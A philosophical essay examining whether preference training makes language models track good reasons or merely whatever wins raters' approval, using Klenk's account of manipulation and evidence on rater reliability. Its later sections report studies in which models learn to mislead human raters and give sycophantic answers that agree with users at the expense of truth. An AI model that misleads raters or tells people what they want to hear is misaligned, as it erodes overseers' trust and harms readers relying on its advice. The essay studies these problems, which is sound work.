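# Whether approval from reason-sensitive raters makes preference training indirectly reason-tracking

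## Approval training and the indifference account of manipulation

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which developers adjust the model to give answers people prefer. Raters judge the answers. They may be paid annotators, experts or ordinary users, though other AI models now do some of this work too. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and the leading chatbots have since gone through some version of it. Because preference training makes approval the standard for what a model writes, it bears on an older question in moral philosophy about when influence is manipulation. On one recent account, influence is manipulative when someone chooses the means of influence for their effect, without regard to whether those means show the audience the reasons it has.

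A 68-year-old woman with a worn, painful knee asks a chatbot whether to have the joint replaced this year. The chatbot recommends a supervised exercise programme first, arguing that exercise eases the pain for many people at her stage, that she can still have surgery next year, and that a replacement is irreversible. Suppose this argument is sound, and that the chatbot makes it because raters liked similar answers during training, which made such answers more frequent. Is the chatbot responding to the reasons for waiting or to the raters' approval?

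A reason, in the sense used here, is a consideration that counts in favour of believing or doing something, whether or not anyone notices it. If the woman has a heart condition that makes anaesthesia dangerous, she has a reason against surgery even if neither she nor her surgeon knows about it. In everyday speech, "reason" can also mean whatever explains an event, as in the reason a bridge fell down. The two senses differ in the knee case, where the reason for waiting is medical but the preferences of people who never met the woman at least partly explain the chatbot's answer.

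A model is reason-tracking when its answers would change if the reasons changed. One sound answer cannot establish that. It would help to know what the chatbot would have written if the woman had already exercised for a year without relief, so that the reasons favoured the operation. It would also help to know what it would have written if her knee had been the same but the raters had preferred bolder advice. In the actual conversation, the reasons and the raters' preferences favour the same answer, so we cannot tell from the conversation alone which of them the chatbot was following.

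### How preference training works

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text from a very large collection of writing. They first train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise have added more questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the next steps, in which developers collect choices, fit a second model to them, and train the language model against that second model.

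To collect choices, developers take a prompt, have the model produce two answers, and ask a rater which is better. In Anthropic's early work, raters also marked the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and could add notes on the conversation, but the developers reduced each preference to a win or loss before training on it. Lambert describes this reduction as common practice. A rater who chose the exercise answer for its medical argument and a rater who chose it for its kindly tone therefore leave the same record. A win means only that the rater thought one answer better than the other, and both may be wrong.

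Next, developers fit a reward model to the choices. This is usually a copy of the language model with a small added component that outputs a single number, the reward, for any pairing of a prompt with an answer. The standard way to connect rewards with choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. In words: the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on how far A's reward exceeds B's. In symbols, with r(A) and r(B) for the two rewards,

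P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of one point raises an answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winning answer. The penalty is about 0.31 if the model put the winner one point ahead, and about 1.31 if it put the winner one point behind.

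Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so the reward scale has no fixed zero and no point that means "well supported". The formula also gives each answer the same reward whoever is judging. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies the theory of voting to this kind of training, points out that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. The reward model must then generalize from a sparse set of comparisons to answers nobody compared, prompts nobody rated, and people who took no part.

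In the last step the language model produces fresh answers to a supply of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to run freely, this would pull the model towards anything that scores well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity they maximise is

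average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models distribute their answers, and is zero when they behave identically. The number β sets how strongly training penalises divergence from the starting model. Optimisation pressure is how far training moves a model from its starting behaviour towards higher reward, and a lower β allows more of it.

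This pressure can be strong. Halpern and colleagues give the result for an idealised case in which training reaches the exact optimum. Each answer's new probability is then proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/β). With β at 1, a lead of one point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. The formula also implies that this stage reweights answers the starting model could already give, even if some were very rare. The model could write the argument for trying exercise before surgery before any rater saw it, and approval made that argument its usual answer.

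The number of judgements varies a good deal. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method others followed, and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI used about a million preference pairs to train Tülu 3, an open model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model.

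Leading developers in 2026 use a mixture of feedback sources, and nobody outside the companies knows the proportions. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, at a dollar or more per comparison and sometimes over ten dollars. Chatbot users supply more by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or choosing between two answers, although some companies use these choices only to compare models, not to train them. AI models also rate answers for less than a cent per judgement, often using written principles or a rubric, a checklist of criteria for the particular prompt. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly skip approval and have a program check whether the answer is correct. No such program exists for questions like the one about the knee, so training on them still depends on the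 preferences of people or AI models.

### Klenk's definition and its functional reading

The suspicion that such training is manipulative needs an account of manipulation behind it. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, an article of 2021, argued against the popular view that manipulation is hidden influence. One of the counterexamples, which Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, concerns a father who does not want his adult daughter to travel to New York. He tells her again and again that her parents will be sick with fear, she feels guilty, and she cancels. Nothing about this is hidden, and it still looks like manipulation. Klenk's alternative locates the manipulation in what the father leaves out of account when he picks his method. A manipulator M aims to manipulate a person S if and only if:

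(a) M aims for S to do, think or feel something, by some method m; and

(b) M disregards whether m reveals to S whatever reasons S may have to do, think or feel it.

Klenk describes the manipulator's thinking as "I would have chosen m even if it did not reveal your reasons". This thought, which need not be conscious, is a counterfactual about the choice of method, m. It is true if the manipulator, wanting the same effect, would still have used m had it lacked the power to reveal reasons.

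Under clause (b), an influence is exempt if M chose it because it reveals reasons to S. The clause can apply even when S has good reasons and M cares about them. Parents who bribe a small child to take its medicine know that the child has a reason to take it, and they care about that reason, but they pick a method that works over one that would show the child why. The definition counts this as manipulation, and Klenk accepts the result because the definition is meant to be morally neutral: an act either is manipulative or is not, but how wrong it is can vary, and it may often be permissible. A method can also reveal excellent reasons and still be manipulative, as when a politician argues well only because good arguments win votes.

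Read literally, this definition applies to agents with aims and attitudes, and it is contentious whether a language model has either. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) loosens the requirement. It replaces the earlier label "carelessness", which wrongly suggested that manipulators are sloppy, with "indifference". It defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective, where the aim of revealing reasons does not explain the choice of means. Unlike "disregards" in the earlier definition, which describes a state of mind, this wording concerns how the means came to be used, a question one can ask about things that have no mind.

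Both halves of the newer definition are then explained in terms of function. An influence is directed at a goal if its function is to affect people, in the way that even a simple artefact can have a purpose. It is manipulative if the means it uses do not have the function of revealing reasons. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, gives the example of websites that make a subscription very hard to cancel. The design's function is to lock customers in, and that function explains why the design is there, even if no one at the company intended to lock in any particular customer. Similarly, a video site's "watch next" panel offers whatever keeps people watching, regardless of whether a video gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

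The example closest to preference training is A/B testing. Many web tools show different visitors different versions of a page, record which version sells more, and then install the winner automatically. Klenk observes that the winner may contain well-known manipulative tricks even though the site's owner wanted only a page that sells. An account that defines manipulation by the intention to trick, such as the one Klenk attributes to Robert Noggle, has trouble with this case because nobody intended a trick. The indifference account avoids this problem because the page was chosen for how well it sold. Preference training works similarly. It generates variants, records which ones people favour, and makes the favoured kind more common, and a developer can run this process without a view on why any given answer won.

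Philosophers disagree about how software comes to have a function. One influential idea is the etiological function, which *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) describes as a function that derives from the causal history of a system or a lineage of systems. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood, because hearts exist now as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Philosophers have used this idea to explain what the internal states of AI models represent, though, as the paper's title indicates, not everyone thinks that project needs it. Applied to manipulation, the idea lets us say what an answer is for, without attributing intentions to the model, by looking at what earlier answers of the same kind did that led training to keep them. For the knee answer, there are two candidate descriptions of that history: that earlier answers of its kind pleased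 raters, or that they pleased raters by showing them good reasons.

Klenk's 2024 article treats preference training as a possible remedy for manipulation, in which human labellers mark outputs as more or less manipulative and developers train the model accordingly. Klenk warns that this depends on how well the labellers recognise manipulation, which users have a poor record of doing. The article lists models tuned for effective influence among possible future uses. But a chatbot trained for approval has already been tuned to have an effect on people, since winning their approval is one. Klenk also sees a danger for the indifference account if it classes every generative AI system as manipulative, because the word would then no longer separate legitimate uses from illegitimate ones. Whether the account classes a model trained on approval as manipulative is therefore a test of the account as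 much as of the training.

### From reasons to reader

Several handovers lie between the condition of the woman's knee and the advice on her screen:

reasons → rater's judgement → reward model → trained model → reader

The chain begins with the considerations that bear on a question, here the state of the joint, the risks of surgery and the benefits of exercise. To judge these, a rater has only two written answers and their own prior knowledge. A rater is reason-sensitive if their approval changes when the quality of the reasons in an answer changes. For example, a reason-sensitive rater will approve of the exercise answer less if someone adds a false claim about surgical risk to it.

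The reward model receives the rater's judgements as a list of wins and losses, from which it must infer what winning answers have in common. It then scores new answers, nearly all of which no rater has read, and the language model is trained on those scores. Direct preference optimisation combines these two steps into one. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model matters only through the behaviour it produces in the model trained on it, so a good match with the raters' recorded choices does not settle what the trained model will do.

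The last step in the chain is the trained model's influence on the reader of its answer, who may never have rated anything. Her reasons include facts about her own heart, job and tolerance for pain that no rater considered, and a non-manipulative influence would have to reveal reasons to her rather than to the raters. Klenk's definition concerns this last step, but whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the model's influence depends on all the earlier steps.

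The defence of preference training, which may be called the inheritance argument, is that raters mostly approve answers because those answers give good reasons, so training that selects for approval also indirectly selects for good reasons. If the reasons had been different, the raters would have approved different answers and the model would now give those, which is what it means for a model to be reason-tracking.

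The opposing view is that training reinforces whatever wins approval, whether an answer wins it by showing reasons or through charm or an air of confidence. On this view, the sound argument about the knee appears because it pleased the raters, and that is indifference in Klenk's sense even if the raters were sensible.

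## The argument that selection by good judges passes on their sensitivity to reasons

The strongest version of the inheritance argument allows for rater error and does not require the model to have a mind. It has four premises and two conclusions.

1. On some kinds of question, raters are reason-sensitive. They approve an answer more when it gives better reasons, and they do so because the reasons are better.
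2. Preference training makes a way of answering more common because raters approved of answers given in that way.
3. If better reasons cause approval, and approval makes a way of answering more common, then better reasons help to explain why it is common.
4. A way of answering has the function of doing whatever explains why training kept it.
5. Therefore, on those kinds of question, the trained model's way of answering has the function of giving good reasons.
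6. The model is also reason-tracking: if the reasons had been different, the raters would have approved different answers, and training would have produced a model that gives those.

The argument doesn't require raters to always be right, only that better reasons make their approval more likely. It covers only some kinds of question, so it could succeed for school arithmetic and fail for investment advice. Its fourth premise takes the etiological idea that a thing's function comes from its history and applies it to answers. The conclusion about function is relevant to Klenk's account of manipulation. The conclusion about reason-tracking matters more to the woman with the painful knee, because she needs advice that would change if her condition did.

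Philosophers have developed this line of thought most fully in debates about whether a language model's words refer to anything in the world. Their arguments concern truth, while the inheritance argument concerns reasons, but most of the steps are the same.

### How training could make truth a model's function

The debate goes back to a puzzle posed by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can look up symbols and find more symbols, but will never learn what any of them stands for. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position, except that it works with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that some models' vectors can nevertheless stand for things in the world. The paper relies on teleosemantics, a family of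 theories that hold that what a state represents depends partly on what the state is for.

A state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke does about fire, and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Information alone would not make error possible. Smoke, for example, cannot misrepresent fire. Evolution kept certain neurons in the visual cortex because they responded to edges in the scene, so they misrepresent when they fire without an edge present.

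Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models meet the information condition through the people who wrote the training text. Most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others have said and written, and they can still talk about it. The selection condition is harder to meet. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and it succeeds if its prediction matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this prediction the model's proximate function and distinguish it from ultimate functions, the broader tasks that a model carries out by predicting text. They find the clearest source of ultimate functions in preference training.

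Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument depends on the raters' instructions. Developers ask raters to rank answers by explicit norms, which usually include honesty or truthfulness, and whether an answer to a factual question is truthful depends on the facts. Training therefore depends partly on whether answers match reality, and they argue that this gives the model "the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements". When the trained model says something false, it fails by a standard established by its training. They limit this claim to domains in which developers stressed accuracy. They add that helpfulness also depends on the world, since advice helps people only if it works. In a 2026 post restating the argument, they say that internal states that help a model produce true answers persist through further training because the information those states carry matters to success.

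Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, spells out the causal claim this argument depends on. Suppose a model answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. It could be reporting a fact or predicting the word that most often comes next, and at present it succeeds either way. Now suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and the news is slow to spread. "Warsaw" is then wrong as a report but still right as a prediction of what people write.

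Williams uses an account from the philosopher Nicholas Shea to decide which task a model is engaged in. On this account, the outcomes that count as success are those that helped to stabilise the behaviour in the past, whether by natural selection, by keeping an individual alive, or by learning from feedback. Training on text prediction does not discourage falsehoods that are common in the text. Raters do mark down wrong answers, and Williams argues that they do so *because* the answers are wrong. Truth is then one of the causes of the model's dispositions, as premise 3 of the inheritance argument requires. Williams concludes only that models trained on feedback can come to have tasks that involve tracking the truth.

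A third version concerns belief. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) start from the premise that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Other mental states are different. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant, for example, has made no mistake. They argue that even if a model trained only on text has an internal picture of the world, that picture is defective only when it leads to bad predictions of text, so a false picture that predicted text better would not be defective. Feedback can change this, because raters can reward truthfulness as well as helpfulness, concision and elegance. If training then selects internal states for their contribution to truthfulness, truth becomes part of the standard for those states, and they can be beliefs.

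This reasoning also applies to the feedback. Where raters share a mistake, a picture of the world containing it would win more approval than an accurate one. If being useful for predicting text does not make truth the standard, it is not obvious why being useful for winning approval should. Hofweber and colleagues speak of feedback that rewards truthfulness, but raters can reward only what looks truthful to them.

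Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, calls Coelho Mollo and Millière's treatment the most sophisticated one in philosophy but rejects its conclusion. The abilities that make people wonder whether a model's words mean anything come from the first stage of training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was already impressive without any training on feedback. Grindrod finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure, added later to improve performance on particular tasks, should determine whether a model's words have meaning. Grindrod proposes instead that a model's words get their meaning from the existing language in which the model takes part, much as a speaker's words do.

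The objection is weaker against the inheritance argument than against the theory of meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their 2026 post that fine-tuning, the general name for training after the first stage, has become more central to what models can do. More importantly, the inheritance argument needs feedback to explain why the model gives one answer when it could have given another, not to create the ability to argue well, just as natural selection spreads mutations it does not produce. But part of Grindrod's point still holds. If medical writing on the internet already recommended exercise before surgery, the model might have given that advice without any raters, and their judgement would then have contributed little to its good reasons.

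### What raters select for

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober used a child's toy to distinguish two meanings of "selection". The toy is a tube with several shelves, each with smaller holes than the shelf above. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and these all happen to be green. There is selection *of* green balls, because they reach the bottom, but selection *for* smallness, because size determines which balls get through the holes and a small red ball would get through too.

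If well-reasoned answers are common among the raters' favourites, that establishes only selection of well-reasoned answers, whereas the conclusion about function needs selection for good reasons. The winning answers may also be longer, more polite or more confident than the losers, and any of these properties could have caused them to win or merely accompanied the property that did.

Williams uses an example of Shea's that seems to favour the defenders. A frog will snap at any small dark thing that flies past. Such things were usually flies, so frogs that snapped at them got fed. The fly's appearance triggers the snap, but the habit lasted because flies are food. Snapping is therefore for catching food, and a frog that catches a speck of dirt has failed, even though the speck looked right. By analogy, a rater approves an answer when it seems true, but the approval is for picking out true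 answers.

The analogy fails because, over many generations, catching flies fed the frogs and catching dirt did not, whatever the frogs took the dirt to be. Preference training has no such difference in consequences between true and false answers, because a false answer that convinces a rater earns the same reward as a true one that convinces the rater equally well. Approval sustained the trained behaviour as food sustained the frogs' snapping, and raters gave that approval to answers that seemed good.

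Several critics reach similar conclusions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that text prediction yields states that represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs expressed in text and annotations. On this view, the model represents what raters think about the knee, but not the knee itself. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. Cojocariu argues that the theory of functions became credible by explaining creatures that feed and flee, and so interact with the world themselves. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the practical point that truths reach a model only through the people who supply its data and feedback, who can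 easily distort them.

The selected property could also be something other than truth or apparent truth. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate writing that its makers constructed. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves raise the possibility that models track features that matter for reward but correspond to no human concept.

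Some arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that true answers seem true to raters 90% of the time and false answers 20% of the time. Suppose also that raters approve 95% of the answers that seem true to them and 5% of the others. Their overall rates of approval are then

true answers: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

false answers: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23

Truth raises the chance of approval from 23% to 86%, which is a large effect, and a defender can fairly say that these raters reward truth. But among the answers that seem true, raters approve 95% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones. Once we know how an answer seemed, its truth tells us nothing more about whether it won. Statisticians say in such a case that the appearance screens off the truth. In general,

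effect of truth on approval = (how much truth raises the chance of seeming true) × (how much seeming true raises the chance of approval)

so the whole effect passes through appearance, and it vanishes if true answers seem true no more often than false ones.

Premise 3 passes this test, since truth helps explain which answers training kept. The difficulty is in premise 4, which says that a way of answering has the function of doing "whatever explains" its survival. Both truth and apparent truth explain that survival. In the frog's case, there was a reason to assign the function to food rather than to the appearance of food, because things that only looked like food failed to nourish. The inheritance argument needs some other reason to choose truth over apparent truth, or good reasons over apparently good ones.

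### Why agreement cannot decide the matter

Even 10,000 comparisons in which raters rewarded the true answer do not show whether they were selecting for truth or for apparent truth, if the true answer also seemed truer to them each time. The two overlap because a rater who rewards a true answer for its accuracy must also think it true. When they overlap in every comparison, both hypotheses give each recorded choice the same probability, so the comparisons leave the odds between them unchanged.

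The same ambiguity applies to trained models. One model might state what is true, while another states whatever raters would take to be true. On prompts where the raters are right, both give the same answers and earn the same rewards, so the rewards don't favour either one. If training still favours one, something else is the cause, perhaps that the starting model could learn that behaviour more easily. A chatbot that gives sound advice on a question raters understand well could therefore be either kind.

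The two hypotheses can be told apart only in cases where the answer raters approve of most is not the one best supported by reasons. Suppose that most raters wrongly believe exercise wears out an arthritic knee faster. They will prefer an answer that tells the woman to rest over the better one. Training will then reward a model that caters to raters more than one that states the truth, and so will push towards catering. Such cases in the training data can only push in that direction because, slips aside, raters who are judging accuracy do not reward an answer for being true when it seems false to them. The most favourable conditions for a truth-stating habit in training are that such cases are rare, or that it is the simpler habit to learn.

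Williams has a similar problem separating truth from word statistics, and proposes an experiment to do it. Writers mention Nigeria together with Lagos more often than with its capital, Abuja. Researchers could alter a model's internal states to match either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the pairs most common in text, and see which change improves its performance more. Williams points out that this test is possible only because the two sets of pairs differ. To test truth against apparent truth in the same way, researchers would need questions on which raters share a known mistake.

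It is much easier to argue that training makes a model track the facts when no rater is involved. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves from the game of Othello without being given the board or the rules. From the model's internal activity alone, researchers could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edit that activity, the predicted moves change to suit the altered board, which is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the board. Legal moves depend on the position and not on anyone's opinion, so a model could not do well by learning a person's misconceptions about the game. A chatbot trained on raters' feedback could do well by learning the raters' misconceptions. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge as an initial ground for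 scepticism that models learn "to tell people what they want to hear", but they argue that models represent the world even so.

### What defenders can answer

A defender's best reply is that a cause can act through something else and still be a cause. Food keeps a frog alive only through digestion, yet nobody concludes that the frog snaps for digestion rather than for food. The truth of an answer likewise has its effect through raters who recognise it. Truth also explains, as appearance alone does not, why so many answers on so many topics seemed right to raters who had never met. Often the answers seemed right because they were right and the raters had some way of knowing it. Two raters are unlikely to have the same private confusions, but the facts are the same for both.

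The inheritance argument seems correct where raters' errors are scattered, because over many judgements those errors tend to cancel out and training consistently favours true answers. It fails where raters make the same mistake, because training then reinforces that mistake. The argument's strength therefore varies with the kind of question, depending on whether raters' errors are mostly individual or mostly shared, which researchers can measure.

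Coelho Mollo and Millière's emphasis on instructions suggests another defence. A court that convicts an innocent person fails by its own standard, because the jury's task was to convict only the guilty. Similarly, when raters following instructions to reward truthfulness approve a convincing falsehood, they make a mistake about truth, which remains their standard. But the raters pass only their verdicts to the model, not the standard behind them. If a website's owner tells the staff that every page must be honest, but lets an A/B testing tool install whichever page sells best, the tool selects the winning page for its sales and not for its honesty.

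Preference training falls somewhere between the court and the website. Unlike the testing tool, raters try to apply the standard to each answer. Without that difference, every sales page and "watch next" panel could also be said to have inherited the function of revealing reasons, since customers have reasons for what they buy and viewers have reasons for what they watch. Defenders of the inheritance argument therefore need the instructions to influence raters' choices, so that the choices change when the instructions do.

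Another defence appeals to how people use the answers. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by the philosopher David Papineau, gives the example of monkeys that run into the trees at one alarm call and look up at another. The meaning of a call depends on what the listeners do in response. The call that sends them into the trees is true when climbing would help them survive, which is when there is a leopard. By the same logic, medical advice is true when following it would help the patient, regardless of any rater's opinion.

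The proposal would give truth the role that food has for the frog if the consequences for readers fed back into training. Consequences did shape the monkeys' responses, because monkeys that responded badly to leopards left fewer descendants. But a rater usually judges an answer soon after reading it, long before anyone has followed the advice and found out whether the knee improved. Customers may eventually abandon a chatbot that gives bad advice, and the company may then train its next model differently. This feedback is slower and cruder than feedback from raters' approval, and it misses harms that users never trace back to the chatbot.

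### Having the function and performing it well

Even if the defenders are right that preference training gives a model the function of telling the truth, it would not follow that the model usually tells the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a model that sometimes invents facts can still have states whose function is to carry information about the world. Similarly, a damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. A prey animal's alarm state has the function of detecting predators, even though its false alarms may far outnumber its correct ones. The animal flees so readily because a false alarm does it little harm, while a missed predator can kill it.

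Hofweber and colleagues separate the same two questions by comparing a toaster with a person who holds contradictory beliefs. The toaster breaks no rules of rationality because none apply to it, whereas the person is subject to those rules and violates them. If the argument from training succeeds, a model is in the person's position rather than the toaster's, and its falsehoods count as failures. The training history that gave the model its function may still not show how often it fails.

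A model can also give excellent answers without having the function of doing so, as a model trained only on text might when the text is reliable. Function is what matters in Klenk's account, but for a reader deciding about an operation, performance matters at least as much.

The inheritance argument concludes both that the model has the function of telling the truth and that it is reason-tracking, but these conclusions concern different kinds of change. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków after training, a model with the function of telling the truth would fail whenever it said "Warsaw", and it would keep saying it until somebody retrained it or told it about the move. The conclusion that the model is reason-tracking rests on the claim that raters would have approved other answers if the facts had been different *before* training. This does not imply that the model responds to facts that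 change afterwards, or to facts about a particular reader. To advise a woman who has already exercised for a year without relief, the model must have learned to adjust its answer to what she tells it. It can learn this only if raters see contrasting cases and judge them differently, or if it generalises well from the cases they did see.

The argument must also move from truth to reasons, a step the debate over reference did not need. An answer might correctly tell the woman to try exercise first, but wrongly explain that exercise regrows worn cartilage. A rater who knows that exercise is the right advice, but not why, may approve it. The answer then inherits the rater's ignorance of the reasons along with the rater's knowledge of what to recommend, even though its explanation was supposed to show the reader why the advice is right.

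## How closely raters' approval follows good reasons

A sceptic could accept the rest of the inheritance argument and still deny its first premise, that raters approve answers for their good reasons. To test this claim about people, researchers need a standard of correctness that does not come from the raters. Most of the evidence therefore comes from questions with known answers, and it is better evidence of whether raters recognise right conclusions than of whether they recognise good reasons.

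### Where raters choose well

Careful people do well on short factual questions. *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports two tests on questions that invite common misconceptions. In the first, an outside researcher chose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions and disagreed with the answer key on 7. In the second, another person answered 250 questions with internet access and about two minutes for each, and 6% of the answers were false. The paper suggests that haste may have caused some of the errors. Each test had only one participant, so the results may not hold for raters in general.

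The evidence closest to the premise comes from medicine, where clinicians have judged reasoning as well as conclusions. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed comparisons in which clinicians chose the better of two AI answers without knowing which models wrote them. The clinicians also scored each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria. In about 5,200 comparisons, the chosen answer scored higher for accuracy 61% of the time, the same 37% and lower 2%. Clinical reasoning scores, available for about 3,800 comparisons, followed almost the same pattern. When clinicians scored the two answers differently for reasoning, they chose the one they scored higher about 96% of the time.

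Elhassan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. They stress the 39% of choices in which the preferred answer was no more accurate than the rejected one. A clinician who picks the clearer of two equally accurate answers has made no mistake, but a reward model can learn only about clarity from that choice.

These figures give the inheritance argument only limited support. Each clinician supplied both the preference and the scores, so the figures compare approval with accuracy as the clinician judged it. A clinician who already liked an answer may also have scored its reasoning generously. The figures support the claim that clinicians approve of answers that seem right to them, but they don't measure how often those answers are right.

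### Difficulty, time and expertise

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people can judge whether a model's output is correct. They gave raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. The raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and earned twice as much if they got it right. Even before the model had any preference training, they were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked and could run it, and they were wrong 31% of the time.

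The answer key for the passages came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. The questions were therefore within human ability, and the three-minute limit probably explains much of the error. A paid rater working through a queue of comparisons is often under similar time pressure.

How closely approval follows good reasons also depends on what raters know. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, ranging from "vaccines are dangerous" to the subtler "the sun is yellow when viewed from space". For each one, a model wrote a sycophantic answer, which agreed with the user at the expense of the truth, and a correction with an explanation. Five crowdworkers compared each pair and were not allowed to look anything up. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions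 became harder.

The researchers told the model to deceive and used the most convincing of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic answer, which made the test much harder than judging most ordinary answers. It was easier in another way, because the crowdworkers were judging someone else's misconception, and people are probably worse at judging a defence of their own.

When no answer key exists, researchers often measure agreement between raters instead. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation spent over an hour on the average comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each expert finds it with probability p, and that their errors are independent. Then

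probability that two experts agree = p² + (1 − p)²

and 71% agreement implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. But if the experts share a mistaken belief, they can agree every time and still be wrong. Agreement is a guide to accuracy only to the extent that errors are independent.

Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. *ReFigBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides. People who compared the same two versions agreed 59% of the time. An automated judge matched the human choice in 47% of cases when it scored the versions almost equally, and in 87% when it scored them far apart. If the same holds for text answers, raters will make most of their errors when the answers are close in quality and choosing the worse one matters least.

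Hiring experts does not remove the disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time. In 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but in 9.2% of these the crowdworkers and the experts chose opposite winners. Jha regards that figure as a minimum, because comparisons on which raters in the same group agree are likely to be easier. These reversals raise more doubt about the inheritance argument than the disagreements between experts do, because if one answer was better, both raters in one of the groups chose the worse one.

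### Random and systematic error

Suppose a rater picks the better answer 90% of the time when paying attention, but clicks at random on one comparison in five. The better answer then wins 82% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its lead in reward shrinks from about 2.2 points to 1.5, so random error weakens the training signal but doesn't reverse it.

Systematic error favours a particular kind of answer. If raters consistently favour a confident tone by the equivalent of half a point of reward, more comparisons only make the estimate of that half point more precise. A reward model that fits a million such choices well will include the bonus, because it helps predict what raters choose.

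Wen and colleagues' programming task allows a rough check on how much raters' errors have in common. A rater's verdict had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If correctness were the only thing connecting two raters' verdicts, they would have a correlation of about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The correlation was 0.63, so raters had a good deal in common besides the truth. The researchers' pilot study suggests that some of this came from how they tested programs. Raters typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program and did not try complicated inputs, so they would tend to miss the same bugs. Adding more raters of this kind would give a more reliable estimate of whether a program passes simple tests, but a program can pass those tests and still fail on complicated inputs.

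Other differences between raters do cancel out. Jha got the same ranking of six models from the crowdworkers' choices as from the experts'. Jha suspects that such differences affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual comparisons. But a reward model also pools many comparisons, so it should learn a difference between crowdworkers and experts mainly where that difference follows a pattern it can detect. There is some sign of such a pattern among AI raters, since the three AI judges Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points.

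Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the more basic doubt that many ratings may not express a settled preference. They examined two datasets in which the same person had scored identical or very similar material more than once. One rater gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded but equivalent requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. Overall, a rater's two scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases in one dataset and 36% in the other.

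Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to explain this. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When a chatbot gave a neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model, one rater scored the reply at 87 and later at 54. The rater may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

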